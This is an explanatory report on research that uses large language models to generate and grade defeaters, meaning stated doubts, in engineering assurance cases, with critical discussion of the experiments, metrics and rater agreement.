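# Using large language models to find defeaters in assurance cases

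## What defeaters are and why people look for them with language models

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a property its users need, such as safety or security. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt some part of an assurance case. Since 2023, several research groups have asked large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to propose defeaters for engineers to consider.

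An assurance case starts with one broad claim, such as that an aircraft is acceptably safe to fly. The case divides this claim into smaller ones about single hazards or subsystems, until a test report, calculation or inspection record can directly support each of the smallest claims. Each step from a set of smaller claims to the larger claim they support is an inference. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) quotes an international standard that calls for a "convincing and sound" argument. "Sound" has its meaning from logic here, so an argument fails if a premise is false or if the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

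*CoDefeater* (2024), a study of language models as critics of assurance cases, includes the claim that a drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission. A small case built on this claim is the example from here on. The evidence for it might be a reading from the battery monitor or a record of the monitor's last test. The inference is that a drone with a good reading will get home.

Managers, business partners, assessors and sometimes the public read assurance cases, according to *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023). Some of those readers have legal power over the system. Stroud traces the British use of safety cases to the inquiry into the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Offshore operators must now submit a safety case showing that they have identified the major accident hazards and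 reduced the risks to as low as is reasonably practicable. Most regulated sectors in the UK use something similar, and standards for cars and railways also call for assurance cases.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

People who write a safety case usually believe the system is safe and often want permission to operate it. This makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe.

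Diemert and colleagues illustrate the danger with a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case was only about eighteen months old, and had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 to produce. Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, found that it "missed the key dangers". The inquiry found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they thought they were writing down something they already knew.

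A sceptic paid to attack that document might have written "unless leaking fuel reaches a hot pipe" beside the relevant claim. This might not have saved the aircraft, since people who are sure of the answer can dismiss even a written doubt. But they would have had to dismiss it in writing, where an assessor could see their response.

### Eliminative Argumentation

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University built a method on this idea. *Eliminative Induction* (2013) proposed judging confidence in a claim by the reasons for doubting it that have been eliminated. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) described confidence as "absence of doubt". The method is now called Eliminative Argumentation (EA). Its users write each doubt into the argument as a separate item, called a defeater, and then try to eliminate it with further claims and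 evidence. The software company BlackBerry QNX adopted the method. According to its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, each engineer now has the job of arguing that the system is unsafe, so confirmation bias usefully leads them to look for problems.

Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, extracted the rules of the notation from its documentation. An EA argument has five main elements:

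- A **claim** is a statement that is either true or false.
- **Evidence** takes the form of a noun phrase "showing" something, as in "test record showing that the monitor is accurate".
- An **inference rule** has the form "if P, then Q", where exactly one of P and Q is the elimination of a defeater.
- A **defeater** states a doubt about a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference rule.
- A **terminator** marks a place where the authors see no need to argue further.

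Authors can add context, which supplies background, and strategies, which explain how they have grouped the items below a claim.

The kind of defeater depends on what it attacks. A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason a claim might be false and starts with "Unless". An *undermining* defeater gives a reason evidence might be unreliable and starts with "But". An *undercutting* defeater describes how an inference rule's premise could hold while its conclusion fails, and it also starts with "Unless".

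*CoDefeater* raises the doubt that the drone's battery monitor may be uncalibrated. This is a rebutting defeater here because it targets the claim. The rest of the following fragment, including the undermining and undercutting defeaters, was invented for this report as an illustration.

- **Claim:** The drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission.
  - **Rebutting defeater (published):** Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated.
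    - **Evidence:** Test record showing that the monitor agrees with a reference meter.
      - **Undermining defeater (author's own):** But the record is for a monitor that a technician has since replaced.
  - **Inference rule:** If the doubt about the monitor is eliminated, then the drone has enough charge.
    - **Undercutting defeater (author's own):** Unless a headwind makes the flight use more charge than the plan allows.

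The headwind can bring the drone down in a field even if the battery monitor is accurate and the test record is correct. Someone who checked only the claims and the evidence would have no particular reason to think of the headwind, so EA has people write down the inference so that they can challenge it too.

The types are less clear-cut than their definitions suggest, because a defeater's type depends on which part of the argument it challenges, and two competent people can lay out the same argument differently. If the case had offered the monitor's reading as its evidence, the same worry about calibration would be a doubt about that evidence, and so an undermining defeater.

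Any answer to a doubt can itself be doubted, so the notation needs a way to end the chain. "Assumed OK" closes a defeater that the team considers obviously false, as they might with "But someone forged the test record". "Is OK" closes an inference rule that is true by its form alone, such as "if the monitor is calibrated, then the doubt that it is uncalibrated is gone". The premise and conclusion amount to the same thing, so an undercutting defeater has nothing to attack. "Assumed OK" is riskier because it lets a confident team dismiss a doubt with only a label. For this reason, *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for a standard record of each defeater, calls for a written rationale, especially when a team dismisses a defeater.

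Some doubts remain after every attempt to answer them. If authors judge such a doubt acceptable, they keep it in the case, marked as residual, so that a manager or regulator can see what risk they are accepting.

### Defeaters inside a positive argument

Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is a rival to EA. It keeps the traditional positive argument, in which evidence supports claims and those claims support higher ones, and uses defeaters to test that argument from outside. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe the procedure in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. A reviewer may start with a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" about any part of the case. Someone then investigates and either dismisses the doubt or develops it into a specific counter-claim with its own supporting argument.

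While the matter is open, the method treats the part under attack as "unsupported", a third value beside true and false. That status travels upward to the top claim, so one unanswered doubt about a drone's battery monitor keeps the whole case from closing. The investigation can end in several ways:

- The team shows that the monitor is calibrated. The defeater is then false, the original argument stands as it was, and the defeater stays in the file as a comment for the next person who has the same worry.
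- The team finds that the monitor really is uncalibrated. It must then change the argument, and probably the drone.
- The team judges the flaw too small to matter and records it as a residual risk.

Under these rules, a defeater that proves true does not normally make the claim false. For example, a battery may be full even if its monitor is uncalibrated. The exception is what Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater, which states the negation of its target. Confirming an exact defeater makes the target false, and refuting it makes the target true. A team can use exact defeaters to make an entire eliminative argument in Assurance 2.0, by starting from "the system is not safe" and refuting every reason for believing it.

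EA and Assurance 2.0 disagree partly about what a finished case should look like. EA structures the argument around doubts, while Assurance 2.0 treats an active defeater as temporary, something the team should resolve before anyone relies on the case.

Both methods give precise instructions for handling a doubt once somebody has thought of it, but not for finding doubts. Diemert and colleagues concede that listing doubts only moves the question from "do these claims support the conclusion?" to "have all doubts been identified?" Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, the systematic hunt for ways a system can cause harm, and leave the subject for a separate document. The founding manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), had already expressed hope for "novel automation in the search for defeaters".

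### The Large Hadron Collider case

To test how well a language model finds defeaters, researchers need a real assurance case in which people have already written down their doubts. Very few are public. Millet, Diemert and colleagues explain in *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* that companies treat their cases as proprietary and protect them with non-disclosure agreements, and the published cases tend to be toy examples with claims like "All hazards have been identified". They therefore released a full-sized case in 2023.

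Its subject is the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The collider drives two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light, and a stray beam can wreck the equipment around it. About 4,000 monitors measure stray particles, and when they detect too many, the system has 400 microseconds to steer the beams out of the ring into a large block of graphite.

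The case has 509 nodes, of which 146 are claims and 105 are defeaters. One claim is that a component called the Beam Interlock System will pass on the signal to dump the beam in under 100 microseconds. A defeater to this claim is that damage to the signal loop could interfere with the transmission. The design addresses this by having the loop carry a continuous signal that means "safe to continue". A broken line stops the signal, which triggers the dump.

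Several of the language-model experiments use this case, with its human-written defeaters as the answer key. The numbers of claims and defeaters vary between papers. *CoDefeater*, for example, uses 61 claims and 103 defeaters.

Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, had three senior CERN experts review the answer key. The experts confirmed all 102 defeaters that the authors had rated as relevant. The review also found six relevant doubts that the authors had missed, so the authors had identified 102 out of 108, or 94 per cent. Of the six, the authors had written down two but wrongly set them aside as irrelevant, three were already in the case, phrased as claims, and one was entirely new.

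The list may have been nearly complete, or experts who read someone else's finished argument may seldom come up with new doubts. In the second case, the 94 per cent would overstate how complete the list was, because a doubt that nobody thought of cannot lower the score. The review does not show which explanation is right. Either way, a model that proposes something outside the key is not necessarily wrong. Making the key public also has a drawback, since later models may have been trained on it.

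The work was slow. Viger and colleagues count 91.9 working days for the whole assurance case, including time spent studying the collider and doing other work besides finding defeaters. They call this negligible compared with the ten years it took to build the collider, which is surely true for CERN but might not be for a small drone company.

### The 2023 proposal

In *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* (2023), Torin Viger, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues proposed using generative AI for part of the search. Their argument starts from the fact that EA does not guarantee that engineers will find all the relevant defeaters. Viger (2025) explained why in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk to certification specialists: engineers have blind spots and confirmation bias, and the manual search takes experienced people's time. A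 language model is fast and cheap, and may find defeaters the engineers missed.

Viger also argued that a language model's fabrications do unusually little harm when it is looking for defeaters. Suppose an engineer asks a model whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night, and the model answers yes, thanks to the infrared sensors, when the car has none. If the engineer trusts that answer, they now believe something false and dangerous. If the model invents a doubt instead, an engineer reviews it, finds it baseless and rejects it, so the error leads to too much caution but not to false confidence.

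That is mostly right about a single defeater but less convincing about a hundred, because baseless doubts use up the expert time that the method is meant to save. A team that has rebutted a long list of weak objections may also become overconfident in its system, and *Defeater Cards* warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. Viger's safeguard, that the model should support the engineers' own search and never replace it, works only if they keep searching.

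The 2023 paper proposed a plan but reported no experiments, as Shahandashti and colleagues noted when they began their own tests of GPT-4 Turbo. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) built the tool and tried it on industrial cases.

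## Prompting a model for defeaters: the GPT-4 Turbo experiments

Kimya Khakzad Shahandashti, then a master's student at York University in Toronto, turned the idea into a procedure with Alvine Belle of York, Timothy Lethbridge of the University of Ottawa and others. They planned to test GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, on the EA notation, then use it to propose defeaters for real assurance cases, and finally use it to suggest ways of answering them. Two papers and a thesis report on the first two steps, and the team left the third for future work.

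### A quiz on the notation

Shahandashti and colleagues wrote 22 questions based on the EA documentation. Eight were about structure, such as which types of defeater exist. Seven were about meaning, such as whether a claim should be a noun phrase or a full statement. The remaining seven were requests to write something, such as a claim and a rebutting defeater for it. Two researchers who knew EA well rated each answer from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect).

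The answers averaged 1.125 for structure, 1.78 for meaning and 1.35 for the writing tasks. The overall average was 1.40, which the authors compare to a university grade of A.

The quiz was easier than that grade suggests. The thesis behind the work, Khakzad Shahandashti's *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (2024), includes every question and answer. Three of the seven questions about meaning contain their own answers. One asks how to structure a rebutting defeater, then adds that such a defeater is a predicate attached to a claim and starts with "Unless".

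The marking also looks generous. One of the model's answers wrongly defined "Is OK" to mean that an item has met its safety requirements. The two raters took off only two points in total across all eight structural questions, so they cannot have deducted much for this mistake.

Some of the defeaters were good. For the inference rule that a bridge can support 50 tons if it passes a load test, the model gave the undercutting defeater "Unless the load test does not simulate real-world conditions accurately". This is valid, since a bridge could pass the test and still collapse under real traffic. But the model had also made up the bridge argument, and it is much easier to find a flaw in an argument written for the exercise than in one that engineers have spent months on.

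The quiz therefore tested knowledge of the notation, not the ability to find defeaters in a real case. It also has a weakness as a test of knowledge, because the answers are in online manuals, as Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA point out in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) published the quiz in a conference paper, *Assessing the Impact of GPT-4 Turbo in Generating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, whose title suggests that they tested more than this.

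### Turning an argument into a prompt

The test on real cases came in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, by Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues. EA arguments are diagrams, so the authors first rewrote each one by hand as lines of text. Each line has a code for the element, its wording, and the code of whatever it attaches to. In the authors' example, C1(Light turns on) is a claim and R1(Unless the bulb is defective, C1) is a rebutting defeater attached to it. Part of the drone case would look like this:

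```
C1(The drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission)
R1(Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated, C1)
E1(Test record showing that the monitor agrees with a reference meter, R1)
UM1(But the record is for a monitor that a technician has since replaced, E1)
```

The authors removed the human-written defeaters from each fragment before giving it to the model. Their instructions did the following:

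1. Give the model the role of an assistant that identifies defeaters, list the elements of EA and explain the text format.
2. State a rule for each type of defeater, covering what it can attach to and which word it starts with.
3. Ask for defeaters for each element of the fragment.
4. Tell the model to work step by step, by examining each element, deciding whether it can have a defeater, and choosing the type.
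5. Ask for the output in the same format as the input.

Asking for intermediate steps is called chain-of-thought prompting. The explicit rules were meant to reduce hallucinations, false or invented statements in a model's output.

The experiment varied two parts of the prompt. The prompt included either no worked example (zero-shot prompting) or the light bulb example (one-shot prompting). It also either included or left out context, meaning information about the system from the paper that described it. All four conditions included the rules and the request for step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether either helped.

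### The fragments and their answer key

The experiments used eight fragments chosen at random from the Large Hadron Collider case and a ninth from a Canadian air traffic control system. The ninth fragment contained the claim that aircraft in the same airspace have unique identification codes. Together the fragments had 20 reference defeaters, of which 16 were rebutting, two undermining and two undercutting.

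The fragment called Case 1 shows what the model had to do. Its claim is the one about the Beam Interlock System passing on the dump signal in under 100 microseconds. The model received this claim and an inference rule that said to argue over the foreseeable ways the transmission could fail. The answer key had four defeaters:

- Damage to the signal loop interferes with the transmission.
- The transmission is too slow, taking 100 microseconds or more.
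- A controller loses power, so the signal does not get through.
- A controller does not receive the warning of beam loss within 70 microseconds of its detection.

The defeater about slow transmission only negates the claim. Someone who knew nothing about colliders could write it, and it doesn't identify a cause that an engineer could investigate. The defeater about a power failure is more useful, but a model could match the answer key with either.

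The inference rule is also flawed because it is an instruction rather than an "if P, then Q" statement, which leaves an undercutting defeater little to attack. The rule appears to be the diagram's strategy under a new label.

The key has other oddities. In one fragment, two of the three defeaters are identical. Both undermining defeaters start with "Unless", although the prompt told the model to start that type with "But". A model that followed the instructions would therefore lose marks on any measure that compares wording.

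### What the scores measured

The authors compared the model's text with the reference text in three ways:

- **Fuzzy match** compares the characters in the two texts. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a near-perfect match.
- **BLEU**, a measure from machine translation, looks at how many of the short word sequences in the generated text also appear in the reference. It also runs from 0 to 1.
- **Cosine similarity** compares the words that the two texts use and gives more weight to distinctive words. In this experiment it could also only fall between 0 and 1.

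The script in the thesis calculates cosine similarity from word frequencies, although the paper presents it as a measure of meaning. "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated" and "Unless the charge gauge gives wrong readings" raise nearly the same doubt, but their similarity score would be low because they share only "unless" and "the".

Two people with at least two years' experience of EA also rated each defeater's reasonability from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). A defeater was reasonable if it wasn't in the answer key but could sensibly have been. Unlike the text comparisons, this rating can give credit for a good doubt that the human authors missed.

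Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues report these averages over the nine fragments:

| Prompt | Fuzzy match | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Reasonability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example, no context | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| One example, no context | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| No example, with context | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| One example, with context | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

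### What the results mean

The prompt with no example and no context had the highest fuzzy match score, but the experts gave it the worst rating and considered its output close to worthless.

The thesis's scores for individual fragments give more reason to distrust this measure. With context added but no example, the fuzzy match for Case 6 fell from 0.78 to 0.07. Cosine similarity fell only from 0.86 to 0.74, so the output must still have shared many words with the reference. Three of the nine fragments account for more than four-fifths of the drop in average fuzzy match between these two conditions.

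The text scores may also all be too high. The scripts compare the model's whole output for a fragment with a single block of reference text, from a column labelled "AC", the thesis's abbreviation for assurance case. It is unclear from the scripts whether that block includes the original claims as well as the defeaters. If it does, the model got credit for copying its input.

The expert ratings are more informative. Without context, adding one example improved the average from 4.72 to 2.94, by far the largest gain in the experiment. With context, it improved the average only from 4.00 to 3.89. The example was a single rebutting defeater about a light bulb, so it can't have taught the model anything about colliders. It probably helped by showing what a defeater should look like, and most of the answer key also consisted of rebutting defeaters.

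Adding this background text about the system did not reliably help GPT-4 Turbo. It improved the rating from 4.72 to 4.00 (lower is better) when the prompt had no example, but worsened it from 2.94 to 3.89 when there was one. Khakzad Shahandashti suggests that the context may not have been structured well enough. Without any information about the system, though, a model can only guess which components might lose power.

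Even the best average rating, 2.94, means only "moderately reasonable". The two raters agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54. The thesis gives the same average ratings but reports a Kendall rank correlation of 0.89, which it describes as strong agreement. Both figures can be right, because Kendall's correlation measures whether the raters put the defeaters in the same order, while kappa measures whether they gave the same scores. If one rater always scored a point higher than the other, the correlation would be perfect and kappa would be low. Kappa is therefore the better guide to how far to trust a particular score.

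A kappa of 0.54 is not especially low for this kind of work. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner calculated kappas between −0.02 and 0.44 for two reviewers of another set of generated defeaters, though those reviewers used a different scale.

An engineer would want to know the model's precision, the share of its defeaters that were good, and its recall, the share of the reference defeaters that it found, but the study reports neither. An average of 2.94 could come from a list of mediocre defeaters or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. The mixture would be far more valuable, since an engineer can delete the useless ones. The thesis mentions that the model sometimes produced fewer defeaters than the answer key contained. It proposes a way of estimating the "right number", but in a real case that number is unknown.

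The authors acknowledge several other weaknesses:

- **Training data.** Both source cases appeared in 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo's training data also runs into 2023, so the model may have seen the answers. The authors say that reformatting the fragments reduced this risk. It can't have reduced it much, because the defeaters kept their original wording.
- **Sample.** Eight of the nine fragments come from one assurance case, and with only two undermining and two undercutting defeaters, the results say almost nothing about those types. The authors also treated each fragment separately, so the test missed doubts that arise from how the parts of a case depend on each other.
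- **Translation.** The authors converted the diagrams by hand and could have introduced errors.

The paper calls the quality of its results "relatively moderate", while the thesis's abstract describes the same results as "effective proficiency". The paper's description is more accurate but may still be generous, since three of the four prompts had average ratings of 3.89 or worse.

### From fragments to whole cases

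Some of the same researchers later tested newer models on complete assurance cases. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. Mithila Sivakumar, Belle, Song Wang and Lethbridge had worked on the notation quiz, and all but Sivakumar had also worked on the defeater experiment, so the new study extends that line of work and is not an independent check on it.

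The four cases covered a car's lane management system, the part of Baidu's self-driving software that predicts how other road users will move, a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief, and the security of a messaging server. They used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most common way of drawing assurance cases, and the researchers gave the models text versions. The largest had 76 elements, compared with 509 in the collider case.

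Each model reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard:

- **Argument comprehension:** can a reader follow how the evidence supports the main claim?
- **Well-formedness:** does the structure contain errors, such as circular arguments or claims without support?
- **Expressive sufficiency:** is the argument complete and clear enough to understand?
- **Argument criticism and defeat:** are the premises strong enough for the conclusion, and what defeaters challenge them?

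The researchers tried three prompts. The basic one described the criterion and asked for a review. Another added step-by-step instructions, which for argument comprehension were to identify each problem, describe it and suggest a fix. The longest also included a complete example of a human review. The researchers ran every combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

Two assessors rated a sample and agreed on guidelines, and then one of them rated all 960 reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. The scale again ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). These are the averages over all three qualities and all four criteria:

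| Model | Basic prompt | With steps | With steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

The steps improved every model's score by at least 0.7 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that the prompt with steps and an example was best, but the example made almost no difference, and GPT-4o did slightly worse with it. In the GPT-4 Turbo experiment, by contrast, one example had produced the largest gain. The detailed steps probably already showed the models what to write, so adding an example helped less.

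The reviews explained their criticisms in detail, but the criticisms were often not much help. This weakness matters for finding defeaters, and the average scores don't show it. When the prompt included steps and an example, DeepSeek-R1's reviews scored a strong 1.1 for informativeness but a weaker 3.0 for usefulness on argument criticism and defeat. Across the four models, usefulness on this criterion ranged from 2.7 to 3.55 with the two longer prompts.

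One of the better examples came from DeepSeek-R1's review of the Baidu case, which used the same operational testing logs to support two claims. The model's defeater was that the logs might not cover both design and operational scenarios, which an engineer could check by reading them.

The published case for the pain-relief pump gives the label G3 to two different claims, that the design mitigates overinfusion (too much of the drug) and that it mitigates underinfusion (too little). Only the overinfusion claim lacks support, as DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported, but Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that both did. In a separate review, GPT-4.1 found all the duplicate labels in the case. The models also flagged cases for relying on outside documents that the researchers hadn't given the models. Users who don't supply those documents can expect some false alarms.

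The models also scored the quality of each case. Their averages were similar, mostly around 3 out of 5, but they hardly agreed on individual scores. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A model's overall grade for a safety case is therefore much less useful than a specific criticism that someone can check.

These cases had no answer key, so we don't know what share of their flaws the models found. The duplicate labels offer a small clue, since the models consistently found at least half of them but not always all. A person can easily spot a duplicate that the models missed, but a missed hazard might be harder to notice. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to check and refine the reviews, and that these models could assist human reviewers but not replace them.

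## Checking whether the generated defeaters are any good

Other researchers tried to measure more directly how many of a model's defeaters are worth keeping and how many real doubts it misses. A team at Iowa State University compared a model's output with an answer key, Viger's team asked people who build assurance cases for their judgment, and a third group trained a program to grade defeaters.

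### Matching an answer key

In *CoDefeater*, Usman Gohar and three colleagues at Iowa State compared a model's defeaters with 123 written by people, 103 from an assurance case for the Large Hadron Collider and 20 from one for a small drone. They gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, claims from both cases and asked it for defeaters without showing it any examples. Human raters then judged whether its output completely matched, partly matched or missed each human-written defeater.

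GPT-3.5 completely matched more than half of the reference defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17, or 14 per cent. The raters agreed closely on these decisions, with a kappa of 0.81.

This looks much better than GPT-4 Turbo's results on fragments of the same collider case, although GPT-3.5 is the weaker model. The scoring probably explains much of the difference, because human raters can recognise the same doubt when it is worded differently.

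The result is still easy to overrate. Suppose the key contains "unless a controller loses power" and the model writes "unless the hardware fails". A generous rater might call that a partial match, but the model's version would be almost useless to an engineer. The score also measures only recall, so a model that writes a very long list will score higher, even though someone then has to read the list. Some of GPT-3.5's defeaters were far-fetched, and others repeated each other.

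The model had trouble with doubts about unstated assumptions. One example in *CoDefeater* involves a 10 MHz signal in the collider's protection system. Suppose the claim is that the beam may keep running as long as the equipment detects a 10 MHz signal. This is safe only if nothing else can produce that signal. If electrical noise could imitate it, the beam might keep running when it should stop. An engineer who knows the wiring might think of this, but little in the claim's wording would suggest it to a model. Engineers are also likely to overlook assumptions that nobody wrote down, so this is where they most need help.

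GPT-3.5 also produced five new, feasible defeaters for the drone's battery. They earn no credit when scored against an answer key, so somebody has to judge them on their merits.

### Asking the people who build the cases

Viger's team did this for AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation (AI-EA), the tool developed from the 2023 proposal. They used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for nine fragments of two industrial cases. These were the collider case and a 317-node case for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. According to Rohlinger and colleagues, who later reused the data, the prompts followed three strategies: giving background information, asking for generic doubts, and asking for challenges specific to the context.

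The team first needed a definition of a useful defeater. In a 2025 talk, Viger contrasted two examples. The first was that the cruise-control case might omit some factor, which is true of every assurance case. The second was that the case didn't cover incorrect sensor inputs, so a particular claim might rest on incomplete test objectives. An engineer could act on the second because it explains what the flaw is, where it is and why it matters.

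Reviewers therefore scored each defeater on *what*, *where* and *why*. Each part got 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable. For example, one cruise-control defeater concerned uncertainty about a "black box" radar and machine-learning system. It got 1 for *what* because the uncertainty was vague, 0 for *where* because it didn't identify a particular claim, and 2 for *why* because it included the reason that engineers can't predict the failures of a system they haven't analysed.

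A defeater can be specific and still be partly wrong. One defeater about the collider was its "total reliance" on the beam loss monitors. It scored 2 for both *what* and *where*, but Viger and colleagues describe those monitors as an additional layer of protection. The Beam Interlock System also connects to every system that could damage the collider, and it can dump the beam before the monitors detect any loss. It is fair to ask what happens if the monitors fail, but "total" overstates the problem.

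Viger's 2024 paper and the later talk report several percentages that are easy to confuse, because they answer different questions and don't all refer to the same defeaters:

| Question | Who judged | Which defeaters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it specific and reasonable on what, where and why? | Reviewers | The 171 | About 52% |
| Is it beyond repair, for example completely irrelevant or incoherent? | Reviewers | The 171 | About 5% |
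| Is it a reasonable doubt or a real error in the argument? | Developers of the two cases | The 171 | 25% |
| Would you add it to your own case? | Eight practitioners | Those generated in a separate user study | About 32% |

The most informative of these figures is the 25 per cent of defeaters that the developers confirmed, about 43 of the 171. Even if all of those were also specific on all three parts, the developers were still not convinced by about half of the fully specific defeaters. Most of the output was readable criticism that the developers had no reason to act on.

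People did much better than this on the collider case, where CERN's experts confirmed all 102 human-written defeaters. But the comparison overstates their advantage, because they had removed the doubts they considered irrelevant before the experts saw the list.

If only one defeater in four is good, the value of the list depends on how long it takes to reject the other three. If an engineer needs two minutes for each defeater, reviewing all 171 takes about six hours and yields 43 useful ones, which is very little time compared with the 91.9 working days that the collider case took. If each one requires half an hour of searching through design documents, the list takes almost eleven working days. The practitioners in the user study found the defeaters clear, concise and easy to review, which suggests that each took closer to two minutes than to half an hour, but the reported results don't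 include a time per defeater.

Some of the developers who built the collider case also worked on AI-EA, and Critical Systems Labs, the engineering company that employs several of them, has since added defeater generation to its assurance-case editor. They knew the case well, which makes them good judges of whether a doubt is real, but they also had reasons to want the tool to work.

### What the user study adds

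The eight practitioners used AI-EA while developing assurance cases, so their 32 per cent figure reflects what they decided to put in a case rather than scores on a form. They found the tool especially useful as a sanity check after making a first pass themselves.

In the study, about 23 per cent of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30 per cent only from the model. If these are shares of one combined list, the remaining 47 per cent came from both, so the practitioners found about 70 per cent of the list and the model about 77 per cent. A team that relied on the model alone would have missed nearly a quarter of the defeaters, which supports Viger's advice to use the model alongside the engineers' own search.

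Eight people are too few for precise percentages. The figures show that the model added something to a single reviewer's work, but a second human reviewer might have added as much by finding doubts that the first one missed.

### Why reviewers disagree

All of these results depend on human judgement, and Rohlinger and colleagues used the AI-EA data to measure how far two reviewers agreed on the *what*, *where* and *why* scores. Their calculation for the *why* scores on the cruise-control case shows how Cohen's kappa works. The two reviewers scored 75 defeaters as follows:

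| Score | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 |

They gave the same score to 42 of the 75, an observed agreement of 0.56. If each had given out the same number of 0s, 1s and 2s at random, the chance that both would give a 2 would be 55/75 × 50/75, or about 0.489. The chance that both would give a 1 would be 19/75 × 24/75, or about 0.081, and the chance that both would give a 0 would be almost nothing. These add up to a chance agreement of about 0.570.

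Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the unrounded figures, this gives −0.024. The reviewers agreed slightly less often than they would have by scoring at random.

Both reviewers gave mostly 2s, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. But their raw agreement was also poor, since they disagreed about 33 of 75 defeaters on a scale with only three points.

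The reviewers agreed best on *where*, with kappas of 0.44 for cruise control and 0.33 for the collider, which makes sense because anyone can check whether a defeater names a claim. On *why*, the kappa for the collider was only 0.15. The raters in *CoDefeater* reached 0.81 because they had to decide whether two doubts were the same, which is usually easier to agree on than whether a reason is good. The 52 per cent in AI-EA comes from this second kind of scoring, so different reviewers could easily have produced a different figure.

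### An automatic grader

Rohlinger and colleagues proposed automating the scores to reduce this subjectivity. They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to turn the text of each defeater into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They trained classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, to predict from those numbers whether a reviewer would give the defeater 0, 1 or 2 for *what* and *why*. Some versions also used the structure of the assurance case, such as how closely a defeater's wording resembled that of the claim it attacked.

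The classifiers learned mainly from defeaters the two reviewers agreed on. The researchers then tested the classifiers on 92 defeaters the reviewers had mostly disagreed on. They report that their preferred classifier had an average F1 score of 0.84 and improved agreement by about 40 per cent. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

The choice of test set accounts for much of that improvement. If researchers select defeaters that two reviewers disagreed about, the reviewers' kappa on those defeaters will be low. For *what* on the cruise-control case, the reviewers' kappa was 0.38 over all the defeaters but 0.02 on the test set. For *why*, it fell from −0.02 to −0.50. The classifier's agreement with the two reviewers on *why* was −0.09 and 0.10, which is much higher than −0.50 but no better than chance.

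The preferred classifier's F1 score of 0.84 has a different problem. It appears to count a prediction as correct if it matches either reviewer, so a "2" would be correct whenever one reviewer gives a 1 and the other gives a 2. The classifier predicted "2" in 169 of its 184 predictions for *what* and *why*. Against one reviewer at a time, its F1 scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

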